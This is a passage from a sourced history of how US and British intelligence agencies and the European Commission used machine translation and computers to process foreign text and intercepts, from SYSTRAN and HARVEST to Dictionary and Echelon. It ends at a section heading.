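By 1986 the division was translating 50,000 to 60,000 pages of Russian a year, and its standard product was partly edited. Bostad (1986), in *Machine Translation in the USAF*, described a program that flagged likely errors, such as unknown words, short acronyms, phrases the system had moved and about forty words it often got wrong. Editors checked only the flagged places, about a fifth of the text, and got through 15 to 20 pages an hour. Readers sent back about 1 percent of translations for heavier editing. Bostad took this as a sign that the readers, who were experts in their subjects, accepted the translations.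 But the program could flag only the kinds of error its programmers had anticipated, and readers had no reason to send back a translation if its mistakes made sense.

### Brussels and Luxembourg

The European Commission, the executive of what is now the European Union, had a stronger reason than any American agency to want machine translation, because it had to issue documents in all its members' official languages. Three countries joined in 1973, adding English to those languages. Rolling, who had managed the Commission's first contract, recalled in *The Emergence of MT in Europe* (1997) that its institutions had to hire several hundred more translators.

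Ian Pigott, who worked on the Commission's system from the start, thought it chose SYSTRAN probably because Toma had gone looking for a European customer (Pigott 1993, *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*). Another account credits far-sighted officials. Toma was demonstrating the program in Zurich in 1975, when a Swiss survey found it to be the only working system that could translate unrestricted text between two Community languages. The Commission also already owned a computer that could run it. The Air Force had long used the Russian version, which showed that the program worked, but *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84* (Wheeler 1984) reports that the Commission was buying a small English-French prototype with a dictionary of around 6,000 entries.

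Six translators joined the project in February 1976. In an early test, the machine translated "on the other hand" as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to the body part. After two months, five of the six went back to ordinary translation because they saw little future in the machine.

Van Slype tested the 1978 version on 650 sentences for the Commission. Evaluators rated the unedited French output 78 percent for intelligibility and revised human translations 98 percent. Professional translators took 22 minutes to post-edit 100 words, the same time they took to translate 100 words from scratch. Engineers who would use the text took only 8 minutes, and their versions also scored 98 percent, so much of the translators' extra work may have gone into style. Post-edited machine translation cost 475 Belgian francs per 100 words, close to the 500 francs for staff translation of the kind the Commission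 used, but at least 90 percent more than freelance translation. Van Slype's figures resemble ALPAC's, but he recommended continuing, partly because he saw a market for rough, unedited translations.

That market took a long time to appear. The Commission's system translated 4,000 pages in 1988 and 140,000 in 1994, according to *The Use of Machine Translation in the Commission* (Senez, 1995). Senez, who worked in the Translation Service, attributed the growth to a promotion campaign and better computer links, which let officials e-mail a text and get a translation back within minutes. About 80 percent of the 2,500 users worked outside the Translation Service. Most wanted a quick translation of a memo or minutes, or help with writing in a colleague's language, and comparatively few used the system to find out what a foreign document was about.

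The Commission took precautions to keep users from trusting machine translation too much. It reserved legally binding and published texts for professional translators, who still produced over a million pages in 1994. It also printed "RAW MACHINE TRANSLATION" about every 300 words in the output, because some officials were translating into languages they could not read. In a survey, 90 percent of users said they corrected the text or had a colleague do it.

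### Sorting instead of translating

American intelligence agencies moved further towards triage in the 1990s. More foreign text reached them in electronic form, so they could avoid the typing that had made triage impractical in 1976. They also faced more languages after the Soviet Union broke up. The Army took a portable scanning and translation system to Haiti in 1995, and later a 30-pound version to Bosnia, so that soldiers who did not know the language could judge whether a captured document mattered. Pedtke thought machines would take decades to match human translators, if they ever did. But he thought the alternative to machine translation was usually "no translation", because the government would never have enough linguists.

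NSA's main system was CyberTrans, which passed documents to several translation programs, including SYSTRAN. *At Your Service* (Reeder, 2000), written by one of the system's developers, dates its first version to 1995 or 1996 and reports more than 6,000 translations a month by 2000. New users had "an almost Star Trek-like view" of what it could do. In practice, documents arrived with misspellings, missing accents, several languages mixed together or no label identifying the language. Such faults accounted for at least 40 percent of the words the programs failed to translate.

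Two internal NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2018 show what the agency expected of such output. The NSA notice *‘Dr. Dave’ Receives IC Medal for Machine Translation Center Work* (2003) celebrates an award to the founder of the agency's Center for Applied Machine Translation. By then the centre offered translation from more than 60 languages, "at least adequate for scanning and filtering (triage)". The notice contains no test results, but its claim is much more modest than the promises of the 1950s.

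In the second leaked document, *Machines Translating Arabic* (2004), NSA asked for volunteers for a study of how good Arabic machine translation had to be "to be operationally useful". Analysts who did not know Arabic would read output from three systems without knowing which was which, and software would score and time their answers to questions. The announcement predates the test, so it gives no threshold. Still, NSA was asking whether a particular reader could do a particular job with imperfect English, a question ALPAC's critics had wanted asked. White (2000) describes similar American exercises, in which analysts tried to filter documents, extract facts or write summaries using translations of varying quality.

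### Learning from examples

People had written SYSTRAN's rules one at a time. Around 1990, IBM researchers developed statistical systems that instead used large collections of human translations to estimate which English words most probably matched a foreign phrase. Neural systems began replacing these in about 2016. A neural network turns the whole sentence into numbers and generates the translation word by word, basing each word on the original sentence and the translation so far. Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages. They can use the rest of a document as context, and a reader can ask them to explain a doubtful phrase.

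Each change made the English smoother and its mistakes harder to notice. A neural system may produce a natural-sounding sentence with no basis in the source text.

### How good is it now?

Current systems translate ordinary prose in widely used languages well enough that many people routinely read foreign news and correspondence through them. Intelligence work often involves harder text. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 American intelligence analysts who regularly used machine translation for triage. The analysts, who knew little or no Persian, read translated comments from Iranian news sites and marked whether each was relevant to questions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS. They also recorded whom each comment was about and whether it was favourable.

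The twelve analysts who worked from a single neural translation identified the subject correctly nearly 80 percent of the time and the attitude 70.5 percent. Their score for relevance fell between the two, while an analyst who marked every comment relevant would have scored 52 percent. These error rates are not typical, because online chat is difficult to translate and the researchers deliberately included comments that a system had translated misleadingly. They also chose their systems before large language models were available, so newer systems might do better.

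Analysts judged relevance significantly more accurately when they were shown a second neural translation. Adding output from Motrans, an old-fashioned, dictionary-based government program, helped them spot names. Motrans still separates alternatives with a slash and splits unknown words into pieces, much as the Mark II did. Its English is ugly, but each piece corresponds to something in the Persian, so a reader can use it to check a fluent version. CyberTrans, also still in service, offers Motrans for many languages.

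In this kind of work, a human translates whatever the analyst selects before anyone puts it in a report. This takes a translator's time but keeps false alarms out of the report. It doesn't recover relevant documents that the analyst discarded because the machine mistranslated them.

Rare languages remain harder to translate because there is less text to learn from, and slang is harder because it differs from most of that text. Speech recognition adds errors before translation begins. In another leaked document, *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011), the NSA reported good results from searching Spanish speech for keywords, but said that results for Pashto and Farsi suffered from a lack of training data and that noisy radio recordings seriously reduced accuracy. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, though noise and scarce data are still obstacles. Even a perfect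 translation doesn't reveal what a private code word refers to.

Professional translators remain wary. Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in early 2026 and found that they generally favoured using AI tools, provided a trained person checked the result. The translators had an interest in saying so, and a small group recruited partly through personal contacts cannot show how often the tools fail. But officials have got into trouble by leaving out that check:

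- **Police:** In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police released him after a few hours.
- **Courts:** In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge in Kansas threw out drug evidence because a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his car. One of the trooper's questions had come out as something closer to "Can I find the car?"

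A US Citizenship and Immigration Services manual that became public in 2019 recommended free online translators to officers as the most efficient way to read refugees' social media posts. Slang and short messages without context are among the hardest text to translate, and a refugee could lose a resettlement place because of a mistranslation that neither the refugee nor the officer noticed.

### How long did it take?

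In 1954 Dostert thought working translation might be three to five years away. If a service is useful once it regularly gives specialists rough English they are willing to read, it took about ten years, until Georgetown's system and the Mark II were both in use. That was two or three times as long as he had thought.

If "useful" means that a reader can normally rely on a translation of everyday text without an editor, machine translation became useful when neural systems came into wide use in the late 2010s. That took more than sixty years, at least twelve times as long as Dostert estimated. Even now, that reliability does not extend to court evidence or intelligence reports, where a mistake in one sentence may matter more than the quality of the rest.

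## How did the NSA automate the processing of intercepts?

While the Air Force was translating Soviet journals, NSA was using its machines mainly to compare, sort, search and move intercepted messages. It inherited this work from the wartime codebreakers, who had about 750 punched-card machines by 1945, according to Snyder. They also had many special devices, each designed to attack one kind of cipher. These devices could be extremely fast, but they took so long to build that the problem had sometimes disappeared before they were ready.

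In October 1946 James Pendergrass, a Navy mathematician who had just taken a summer course on computer design, proposed buying a general-purpose computer rather than special-purpose devices. He wrote that it "could do everything that any analytic machine in Building 4 can do". Building 4 housed nearly all the Navy's special-purpose devices. In *Growing Up With Computers at NSA*, a panel discussion from about 1972, Eachus, Hagedorn and other computer pioneers at the agency recalled that the proposal had seemed like heresy.

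The Navy paid about $950,000 for its first computer, ATLAS, which worked more than 90 percent of the time. The Army's engineers built their own, ABNER, and had it running by April 1952. ABNER broke down much more often, but it had instructions designed for codebreaking.

### Counting coincidences

One of those instructions, nicknamed "Swish", compared two streams of characters, counted the places where they matched, and shifted one stream for the next count. Codebreakers needed these counts for the index of coincidence, a test that can reveal that a sender has used the same stretch of key for two messages. William Friedman, who later founded the Army's codebreaking office, devised the test in the early 1920s.

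Suppose a clerk enciphers each letter by adding a key letter to it, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and starting again after Z. The clerk carelessly uses one key twice:

| Line | Letters |
|---|---|
| Key | Q J X B W K R M V D H T |
| First message | S E N D T H E P I P E S |
| First message, enciphered | I N K E P R V B D S L L |
| Second message | N E E D M O R E C O A L |
| Second message, enciphered | D N B E I Y I Q X R H E |

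The first letter is S (18) plus Q (16), which makes 34, and subtracting 26 leaves 8, or I. Both messages have E in second place and D in fourth. The key letters in those places are also the same, so the enciphered lines match there too, with N in second place and E in fourth. A codebreaker who sees only the enciphered lines can count these two matches, and would find none after shifting either line by one place.

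Luck would produce two or more agreements in twelve letters about one time in thirteen, so this example proves nothing. Longer texts give better evidence. Random letters agree about 3.8 percent of the time, but letters of ordinary English agree about 6.7 percent of the time, because common letters such as E often line up. Over 1,000 letters, a codebreaker would expect about 38 agreements if the keys were unrelated and about 67 if they were the same. Messages with unrelated keys would produce 67 or more only about once in 80,000 comparisons. But comparing every pair among 5,000 messages takes about 12.5 million comparisons, enough to produce roughly 150 false alarms. Someone then had to try to recover readable text from each promising pair.

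ATLAS and ABNER delivered much of what Pendergrass had promised. ATLAS was good at statistical work and, according to a short NSA history, helped attack the Soviet espionage telegrams of the VENONA project. People still chose the messages, prepared the tapes and decided what a high count meant. The computers also did little to help with the volume of intercepts. ATLAS read only 140 characters a second from paper tape, later 300, and had no magnetic tape for storing large files.

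### NOMAD

NSA's predecessor ordered NOMAD to deal with that volume. It was to be a giant sorting machine with a large magnetic-tape memory, and its name reflected the idea that data would wander about the tapes without a fixed address. Raytheon, an electronics company, won the contract in September 1951. It was not the lowest bidder, but it seemed to understand the problem best.

Raytheon's engineers were still choosing between basic types of memory and circuit well after work had begun. One of their tape experts resigned in early 1953. The project manager failed to get full security clearance, so NSA could not easily explain to him why it needed certain features. The government cancelled the contract in June 1954, after spending about $3.25 million. By then Raytheon had built three test models of the tape drive, which used tape three inches wide that started and stopped a hundred times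 a second.

Snyder's account, which is more detailed than NSA's short history and was written much closer to the events, shows that NOMAD was never completed. The short history says that NOMAD could not cope with the growing quantity of intercepts, which implies that it was a working machine that was too small. Snyder faulted the agency as well as the contractor. The agency had ordered construction before settling the design, had not looked closely enough at what the bidders could do, and had too few technical staff to supervise the work.

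Several less ambitious machines took over NOMAD's intended work. From 1955 NSA rented or bought IBM's business computers, which were designed for long lists, and used them for sorting and indexing. It also developed BOGART from a plan for a smaller computer that would have cleaned up raw data for NOMAD, and had five BOGARTs by the end of 1959. They proved so reliable that staff wanted them for other jobs, and cleaning up data became a smaller part of their work. One engineer on the panel doubted that anything came into the agency without going through BOGART, but clerks still had to key in whatever arrived on paper.

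### HARVEST

In 1955 IBM offered NSA an advanced computer called STRETCH for a fixed price of $3.5 million. NSA's engineers thought this was a bargain but turned it down because IBM had not yet proved its fast memory or tape system and had not designed the machine for their kind of work. NSA instead spent almost $2 million on studies of the memory, tapes and design before ordering a special version, HARVEST, in 1958. By doing the studies first, it corrected one of the mistakes it had made with NOMAD. HARVEST still arrived 15 months late, in early 1962, and cost 32 percent more than estimated.

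An ordinary computer fetched an instruction, fetched a piece of data, did something to it and started again. HARVEST could also work on a continuous stream of characters, in a much more elaborate version of ABNER's Swish:

1. Two input units drew characters from memory, for example from two messages that an analyst wanted to compare.
2. A logic unit compared or combined each pair of characters.
3. A table unit used the characters themselves to calculate where in memory the relevant entry would be, so the machine did not have to search a list item by item.
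4. Counters kept tallies and could change what happened next when a total reached a set level. Other circuits watched for particular characters.
5. An output unit sent the resulting stream back to memory.

The programmer set all this up in advance, and the machine then processed a character about every 0.3 millionths of a second, slower than the planned 0.2.

HARVEST's tape library, TRACTOR, met nearly all its goals. It held up to 480 cartridges containing about 44 billion characters. When a program needed a file, the equipment found the cartridge, mounted it and threaded the tape without an operator's help.

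Writers often say HARVEST was 100 to 200 times faster than other computers, which overstates its lead over the other machines NSA had when HARVEST came into use. *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) gives the figure as an estimate made before NSA ordered the machine. In 1957, 14 programmers and three engineers worked out on paper how long HARVEST would take on 15 typical problems and compared the results with the equipment of the time. For jobs that were mostly sorting, they expected it to be 50 to 100 times faster than an IBM 705. The finished machine was slower than its design, and by July 1962 NSA was also installing IBM 7090s, which were more than five times as fast as the IBM 704s it had been using in 1957.

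The second figure, for keyword scanning, comes from i360Gov, a website about government technology. It reports that HARVEST once scanned more than seven million messages of about 500 characters each in 3 hours 50 minutes, looking for any of 7,000 words or phrases. It attributes this to "one efficiency report from the 1960s", without naming the author or the date. The figure is at least plausible, because it works out at about 250,000 characters a second, less than a quarter of the top speed of a TRACTOR tape. HARVEST's table unit also suited the task, since a program could use a word's letters to check whether it was on the list.

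If the report was accurate, HARVEST could process more than five months' worth of unenciphered Russian messages, at the 1952 rate, in an afternoon. But the report measured only speed, not how many of the chosen messages were worth reading or how many important ones contained none of the 7,000 terms. Staff at Arlington Hall had at least occasionally searched the human scanners' burn bags.

HARVEST was also idle or unproductive for much of its early life. Walter Jacobs, who helped plan its operation, told the panel that after about a year and a half it was doing productive work for only 15 percent of its running time. Another three and a half years passed before the agency could say that the machine had been worthwhile. Programmers needed new languages and a great deal of training to use its unusual features. According to NSA's short history, HARVEST was very difficult to use and never managed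 to run several programs at once, which its designers had planned for it to do. In 1977 Snyder wrote that it had done jobs "not conceivable for any other computer". These judgements are compatible, since NSA kept HARVEST for 14 years and spent the first five learning to use it.

None of this eliminated the backlog. Snyder wrote that however powerful the new equipment was, "we never seemed to catch up", because analysts kept finding new ways to attack growing volumes of data. In 1956, before HARVEST had been designed, NSA's director, Ralph Canine, demanded a machine a thousand times faster than those in use. The resulting research project, LIGHTNING, had a five-year budget of $25 million. It produced 320 patent applications and some useful components, but most later commercial computers used other technology.

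### From the analyst's desk

In the early 1950s, an analyst who needed data processed by computer handed it over and waited three or four days for the results. Hagedorn, who ran NSA's computer operations, recalled cynics saying that data went in and results never came back. NSA tried to fix this by putting terminals in the analysts' own offices.

The NSA's automation began in 1956 with a small computer and four terminals. Each user could run a program for up to 15 minutes, and nobody kept records of who used it. The computer was slow and could read in only ten characters a second, but analysts learned to program it themselves. The agency replaced it in 1960 with ROB ROY, a BOGART computer with five terminals that was several hundred times faster. So many people wanted to use ROB ROY that operators ran some of their jobs at night and at weekends.

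The next system was RYE, named after its software. NSA received its first Univac 490 computer for it in August 1963 and planned to connect 30 terminals, with a second 490 to share the load or take over if the first failed. Users could submit jobs at the same time, and the software ordered them by priority. Johnson considers RYE ideal for handling many small jobs at once. It also processed the summaries that intercept stations sent in by teleprinter.

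RYE seems to have done largely what its planners had promised. NSA's short history lists it as supporting current operations when the agency was also running IBM 370s, which IBM introduced in 1970. Hagedorn estimated that by about 1972, at least 2,000 people at NSA knew both programming and their own profession. Analysts still had to decide what to ask and whether the answer made sense. They also still had to wait, though now partly for the computer rather than for a programmer.

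### Getting Morse into the computer

Intercept operators copied Morse code by ear and typed it on paper. Couriers took weeks to bring the pages to Washington, so staff at the stations also wrote summaries and sent them ahead by teleprinter. Juanita Moody, a senior manager, told one group of analysts in 1961 that they were doing a tremendous job of "producing history" but were not producing intelligence.

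Moody and Frank Raven, a leading codebreaker, wanted the operator's typing to go straight into a computer. After trials in 1960 and 1961, NSA settled on a modified teleprinter called the AG-22. The operator still listened and typed, but also used extra keys to mark details such as the sender's callsign, the frequency, and the start and end of each message. The AG-22 produced both a printed page and a punched tape that carried these labels in a standard form, so nobody at headquarters had to retype the message.

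This solved the typing problem, but the teleprinter lines home carried only 60 or 100 words a minute and were already overloaded. NSA therefore built a separate network, STRAWHAT, which sent data at 9,600 bits a second and could feed it directly into a computer. Johnson dates the first circuit to December 1968, a year earlier than another NSA account does.

The next problem was handling the tape. A large station had rows of AG-22s, each producing coils of punched tape that someone had to collect, track and carry to the communications room. Johnson writes that an analyst could be "buried in tape before the end of the shift". NSA responded with the Improved AG-22 Terminal System (IATS). It connected up to 128 operators' positions to one Honeywell 316, a small computer that cost $12,500 and recorded everything on magnetic tape. The station usually transmitted the contents every six hours. Censors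 removed the budget from some copies of Johnson's history, but the VIP Club, a Minnesota group that collects the history of Univac computers, quotes the passage with a figure of $10 million in 1968.

At headquarters, programmers had to write new software to receive this large volume of data and pass it to IBM computers, which did most of their work overnight so that analysts had the results in the morning. Intercepts that had once taken weeks to arrive could now arrive within a day. But Johnson points out that the new forwarding methods did not change collection. Operators still spent most of their time searching for signals.

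Teleprinter signals were easier to automate than Morse because their pulses were regular in length, while those sent by a human operator varied. By the 1960s some stations had a computer that decoded unenciphered teleprinter traffic as it arrived, scanned it for keywords and raised an alarm when it found one. At other stations, operators recorded the signals on magnetic tape and sent the tapes to NSA, where machines had to convert them before computers could read them. NSA received 17,000 reels in July 1961 alone, and most of the growing stock sat in warehouses waiting for conversion.

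NSA began a crash programme in 1962 to convert these signals at the stations instead. Censors removed the names of the systems, the targets and most of the next several pages from the version of Johnson's history released in 2007, so readers cannot tell from it whether the programme cleared the warehouses.

### Telemetry

Missiles under test send back telemetry, radio signals that report measurements such as pressure, temperature and acceleration. An eavesdropper who intercepts the signals can try to work out how well the missile performs, but many measurements share one signal, and the eavesdropper has no list of which is which.

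Stations recorded the signals on magnetic tape and sent them to NSA's National Telemetry Processing Center. From 1969 the centre used TELLMAN, its first system to rely heavily on a general-purpose computer, to turn the recordings into measurements on computer tape. Other analysis centres then worked out which sensor had produced each series of numbers and estimated the missile's performance. According to an exhibit text from NSA's museum, the results helped shape defence policy and guide treaty negotiations.

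TELLMAN separated and recorded the measurements automatically, and specialists interpreted them. Neither NSA's museum nor its short history records what TELLMAN was expected to achieve or how large its backlog was. In the early 1980s, NSA replaced it with RISSMAN, which handled more kinds of signal, broke down less and cost less to maintain. RISSMAN often ran around the clock until the end of the Cold War, so it evidently had plenty of tapes to process.

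### Why did this go better than translation?

NSA regularly used most of the machines described here and replaced several with larger ones of the same kind, while machine translation had only one large American government user by 1970. This difference might be because NSA's tasks had answers that someone could check, and its expert users often worked beside the people who built the machines.

The first explanation fits codebreaking well. A guess about a key is almost certainly right if it turns two streams of nonsense into sensible Russian, and a wrong guess wastes only some time, so a false alarm from the coincidence test did little harm. Sorting and data transmission were checkable too, since anyone can see whether a list is in order or a message has arrived intact. But a biologist who read about "cages" in a machine translation could not check the word without going back to the Russian.

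A programmer could easily confirm that HARVEST had found every message containing "uranium", but analysts needed to know which messages mattered, and no list of words could settle that. Machine translation had a similar problem. The Air Force's Mark II was very good at finding Russian words on its glass disc, but its readers wanted to know what the sentences meant. Readers of a bad translation could at least see that the English was bad, whereas nobody saw the messages that a keyword list had missed.

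The second explanation has some support in NSA's history. The analysts who programmed ABNER worked so closely with its engineers that they added 16 new instructions after the machine was partly built. By contrast, NOMAD's managers could not discuss the problem freely with their contractor. In the mid-1950s, as programming became a separate occupation, Hagedorn saw colleagues produce elegant programs long after the intelligence problem had changed. The machine room then began to recruit people who knew the analysts' work.

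But close contact did not guarantee success. In the 1960s NSA worked with IBM and the tape company Ampex on TABLON, a central data store for the whole agency. It failed because Ampex could not make a good enough tape drive and the system needed too much software. HARVEST succeeded even though, according to i360Gov, staff draped its printer in black cloth to keep the computer experts from seeing the results. Georgetown's translation team, by contrast, studied its program's mistakes in great detail.

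Money probably mattered as well. LIGHTNING's budget alone was larger than the roughly $20 million that all federal agencies had spent on machine translation by 1965. The NSA could lose $3.25 million on NOMAD and still order a better system four years later.

NSA also chose easier tasks. In describing its computers up to 1963, Snyder mentions preparing specialised dictionaries, but no program that translated text or recognised speech. In the 1960s NSA built equipment that digitised speech, but only to encrypt American telephone calls. Jacob Gurin hoped for voice recognition but did not get it, and linguists continued to listen to recordings and translate them. NSA's record might look much more like the Air Force's if it had tried to automate that work on the same scale.

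Secrecy makes the comparison harder, though it does not hide every failure. NSA's historians write quite openly about NOMAD, TABLON and the slow start of HARVEST. Burke, a university professor whom NSA brought in, wrote a history of early automated codebreaking, and its foreword warns of rivalries and bureaucratic obstacles. Censors are much stricter about what the machines achieved against particular targets. They even cut the panel's examples of early programs for ABNER and ATLAS.

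In February 1965 Richard Bissell, a former CIA officer, completed an 86-page study of NSA's efforts against the most difficult cipher systems. The study might have served the same purpose for codebreaking that ALPAC served for translation. The Black Vault's *The Bissell Report of 18 February 1965* provides a version with many earlier cuts restored, but some passages are still censored. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that NSA's machines were fast, heavily used and worth replacing. They have much less evidence about how often those machines produced intelligence that the agency would otherwise have missed.

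## How did GCHQ automate, and what is known about it?

GCHQ inherited Colossus, one of the most advanced machines of the Second World War. The Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers built it for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, to attack the teleprinter cipher that senior German commanders used. Colossus read an intercepted message repeatedly from a loop of paper tape and used counts to measure how well the letters fitted different settings of the cipher machine. It read 5,000 characters a second, according to Randell in *The COLOSSUS*. ATLAS, which the US Navy's codebreakers received nearly seven years after Colossus reached Bletchley, read 140 characters a second.

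Britain dismantled eight of its ten Colossus machines after the war, but The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer* reports that GCHQ kept using the technology until the early 1960s. Bill Marshall, an engineer who repaired Colossus in the 1960s, had a few circuit diagrams but no detailed handbook, and nobody told him what the machine was doing. The government said nothing publicly about Colossus until October 1975.

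British computer companies therefore could not study the designs, though they benefited from some of the people involved. Max Newman, whose section at Bletchley had used Colossus, moved to Manchester University in 1945 and helped start computer research there. The Manchester company Ferranti turned the university's computer into a commercial product. GCHQ's secrecy had a similar effect in the 1970s, when its mathematicians worked out public key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The government did not reveal this until 1997, long after American researchers had independently published the idea.

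### From special machines to Cleopatra

GCHQ was slower than the Americans to want general-purpose computers. The computer historian Simon Lavington, interviewed by Cooper for *The Ferranti Mark 1*, thinks this was partly because the computers were unreliable and partly because GCHQ had invested heavily in special-purpose machines. Each of these machines could handle only one problem, but was roughly 10,000 times faster at it than a general-purpose computer.

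GCHQ developed one of them, Oedipus, with the British companies Ferranti and Elliott. *In the footsteps of Colossus* (Lavington, 2006) describes its large associative memory, which found an item by its content instead of its address. This suits codebreaking because the machine can check at once whether a group of characters matches anything in the memory. Oedipus could also search its magnetic drum as the drum turned.

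GCHQ's first general-purpose computer, a Ferranti Mark I*, arrived in September 1953, almost three years after ATLAS. GCHQ added its own equipment and named the installation Cleopatra. It did not work satisfactorily until spring 1955, according to Our Computer Heritage's *Deliveries of Ferranti Mark I and Mark I* (Mark I Star) computers* (2024). In 1958 or 1959 GCHQ sold the main computer to a scrap dealer, who sold it intact to an aircraft engine company near Coventry, where it ran until 1964.

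### An exemption from buying British

By the 1970s GCHQ had better computers than most of the British government. Ministers pressed departments to buy from International Computers Limited (ICL), which the government had helped create by merging struggling British firms. Aldrich shows in *GCHQ and UK Computer Policy* that GCHQ could usually avoid this by arguing that its machines had to be compatible with NSA's. GCHQ bought mainly from IBM, and in 1977 it acquired a Cray supercomputer.

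GCHQ did have to take one ICL machine, a 4-70. Teddy Poulden, who coordinated GCHQ's technical services, told the Cabinet Office about it in 1971. The central computer group, which did the main codebreaking, would not even look at the machine, so GCHQ gave it a minor task. It eventually worked because GCHQ's specialists spent more time on it than most other customers could have. The Foreign Office had no such specialists and no exemption. The policy was meant to support British computing, but it delayed adoption there because the Foreign Office was so afraid of getting a poor ICL machine that it resisted computers altogether.

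Poulden argued that ICL sold too few machines to pay for its research and needed to join a larger group. The Japanese company Fujitsu bought it in 1990. ICL's next range of computers probably did better than he expected. *Project Spaceman*, a history of early British computer security, reports that government teams spent two years trying to break into one of these machines and found its operating system remarkably robust. The history also argues that GCHQ's distance from ICL reduced the agency's influence over British computer policy and left mainstream computer security to the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office.

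GCHQ's budget is harder to establish than its purchases. In Hansard (1969), the record of Parliament, a minister gave these figures for GCHQ and the department that protected British communications:

| Year | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–60 | 1,505 | £2 million |
| 1964–65 | 1,761 | £3 million |
| 1968–69 (estimate) | 2,022 | £4 million |

£2 million was about $5.6 million at the exchange rate of the time. NSA's LIGHTNING research project alone had a budget averaging $5 million a year. But the British figures cover only money from the Diplomatic Service's budget, and the armed forces ran many of the intercept stations. GCHQ had 6,228 staff when the government first published totals for its intelligence agencies in the 1990s, according to Statewatch's *UK employs 10766 spies*. The figures given to Parliament in 1969 probably left out much of the workforce, so they cannot show how many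 times larger NSA was.

### What the allies shared

Britain and the United States signed their signals intelligence agreement, later known as UKUSA, in March 1946. It covered every stage of the work, including collection, codebreaking, decryption and translation. They agreed to exchange the results and, with some exceptions, the methods. Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined.

In *Behind the Enigma*, a commentary on his authorised history of GCHQ, Ferris (2021) explains that the five agencies divided the work and that each had to contribute to keep receiving from the others. Britain's contribution included places to listen from, such as Cyprus and Hong Kong. Aldrich calls the bargain "trading terrain for technology" in *GCHQ*.

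Sharing also let GCHQ learn from American failures. In 1965 American agencies began COINS, a network meant to let them search one another's computer files. Four years later GCHQ's director, Joe Hooper, gave the Cabinet Office a gloomy account of it. The agencies used different file formats and different terms for the same things, and fewer than 20 percent of enquiries got an answer. Poulden also thought COINS was a costly failure, but in 1971 he still predicted that computer storage of intelligence would spread through the Western agencies within ten years. NSA already kept almost all its finished reports on computer. GCHQ and NSA had more success with a smaller joint project to standardise the spelling and location of Russian place names.

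The arrangement restricted GCHQ's cooperation with other countries. Poulden said GCHQ could not work with France on computer security because it relied on American expertise that it was forbidden to disclose.

### The Dictionary computers

From 1969 GCHQ had a station at Morwenstow in Cornwall for intercepting satellite communications. Journalists later reported that this station and others run by the five partners selected messages with computers called Dictionary. The most detailed accounts come from Duncan Campbell, a British journalist, and Nicky Hager, a New Zealander whose 1996 book *Secret Power* drew on interviews with intelligence staff. Together they describe a process like this:

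1. Equipment at the station separated the satellite signal into individual telexes, faxes and calls.
2. The Dictionary computer compared each text with lists of names, subjects, addresses and telephone numbers. A list could require a combination of terms, such as a country's name together with a type of weapon.
3. The computer labelled each match by subject and sent it to the agency that had asked for it.
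4. Analysts at that agency read the matches and decided what to translate, summarise or pass on.

Hager reported that each agency wrote its own lists, that New Zealand's station held separate lists for the other four agencies, and that nobody in New Zealand read what those lists selected. Campbell reported that stations forwarded nearly all of their selected messages unread, whereas their staff had previously known what they were intercepting and for whom. If this is right, automation removed a check, because a host country could no longer easily see what its allies were collecting there.

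Selecting telephone calls was harder. A computer could match the number dialled, but Campbell (1999) concluded in a report for the European Parliament that no effective system yet existed for picking out calls by the words people spoke. Many newspapers had reported that one did. Campbell later complained in *Inside Echelon* that much of the writing about Echelon was exaggerated or wrong.

*Echelon and its role in COMINT*, a paper by Campbell in the online magazine Telepolis, describes Echelon as NSA's code name for a system that intercepted civil satellite communications. Popular accounts used the name for the entire listening network. An internal NSA newsletter, which Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2015, supports Campbell's narrower meaning. It describes ECHELON as part of a programme that NSA set up in 1966, and says that ECHELON collected and processed traffic from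 the Intelsat communications satellites.

Governments admitted much less. Britain first acknowledged GCHQ's intelligence role in 1982. In 1999 the head of Australia's signals agency confirmed that it cooperated with its partners under UKUSA, and in 2010 Britain and the United States released the text of their original agreement. These disclosures confirm the alliance but do not describe how its computers selected messages.

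The European Parliament set up a committee in July 2000 to find out whether Echelon existed and whether it threatened European industry. Its rapporteur, Gerhard Schmid, said before the report was finished that there was no hard proof of either, according to Telepolis' *Echelon hopelessly overestimated*. In its final report in July 2001, the committee still found no formal proof. But according to the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*, it concluded that the existence of a global interception system run by the five countries was "no longer in doubt", because so many statements agreed, including some from American sources. Parliament adopted a resolution on the report that September by 367 votes to 154. In it, Parliament also judged that the system was probably much less powerful than some of the media had assumed.

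The committee's conclusion about the network was reasonable, and the leaked newsletter has since strengthened it. But the inquiry was not fully independent of the journalists, since Campbell had written reports for the same parliament. What is known about the details of the lists still comes mainly from his sources and Hager's.

### British research on translation

Britain also had public research on machine translation. The philosopher Margaret Masterman founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit in the 1950s, and the American National Science Foundation paid for some of its work. Masterman's group tried to use a thesaurus, which groups words under headings, to choose between a word's meanings. If "plant" appears under both vegetation and industry, and a nearby word, "steel", appears only under industry, the program chooses the industrial meaning. This was more systematic than writing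 a separate rule for every word, but it was open to Bar-Hillel's objection that nearby words can suggest the wrong meaning.

From 1959, the National Physical Laboratory, a government laboratory near London, worked on translating Russian scientific papers. Its researchers tested the translations on scientists who might use them and published their findings in 1967.

Aldrich, citing Joint Intelligence Committee papers from 1970, reports that GCHQ was eager for progress on machine translation, but that high costs and complexity had so far kept it from succeeding. He does not mention the Cambridge unit or the laboratory, so his account gives no evidence that GCHQ funded or used their work. GCHQ could have followed both groups through their publications without leaving any trace.

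For much of the 1950s, Britain also addressed its shortage of linguists more cheaply, by training conscripts. History Today's *Beyond Bletchley* describes the Joint Services School for Linguists, which taught them languages, mostly Russian, from 1951 until conscription ended in 1960. Many of them later listened to Soviet radio traffic. This supply of linguists may have made machine translation seem less urgent in Britain than in Washington.

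### What Ferris could print

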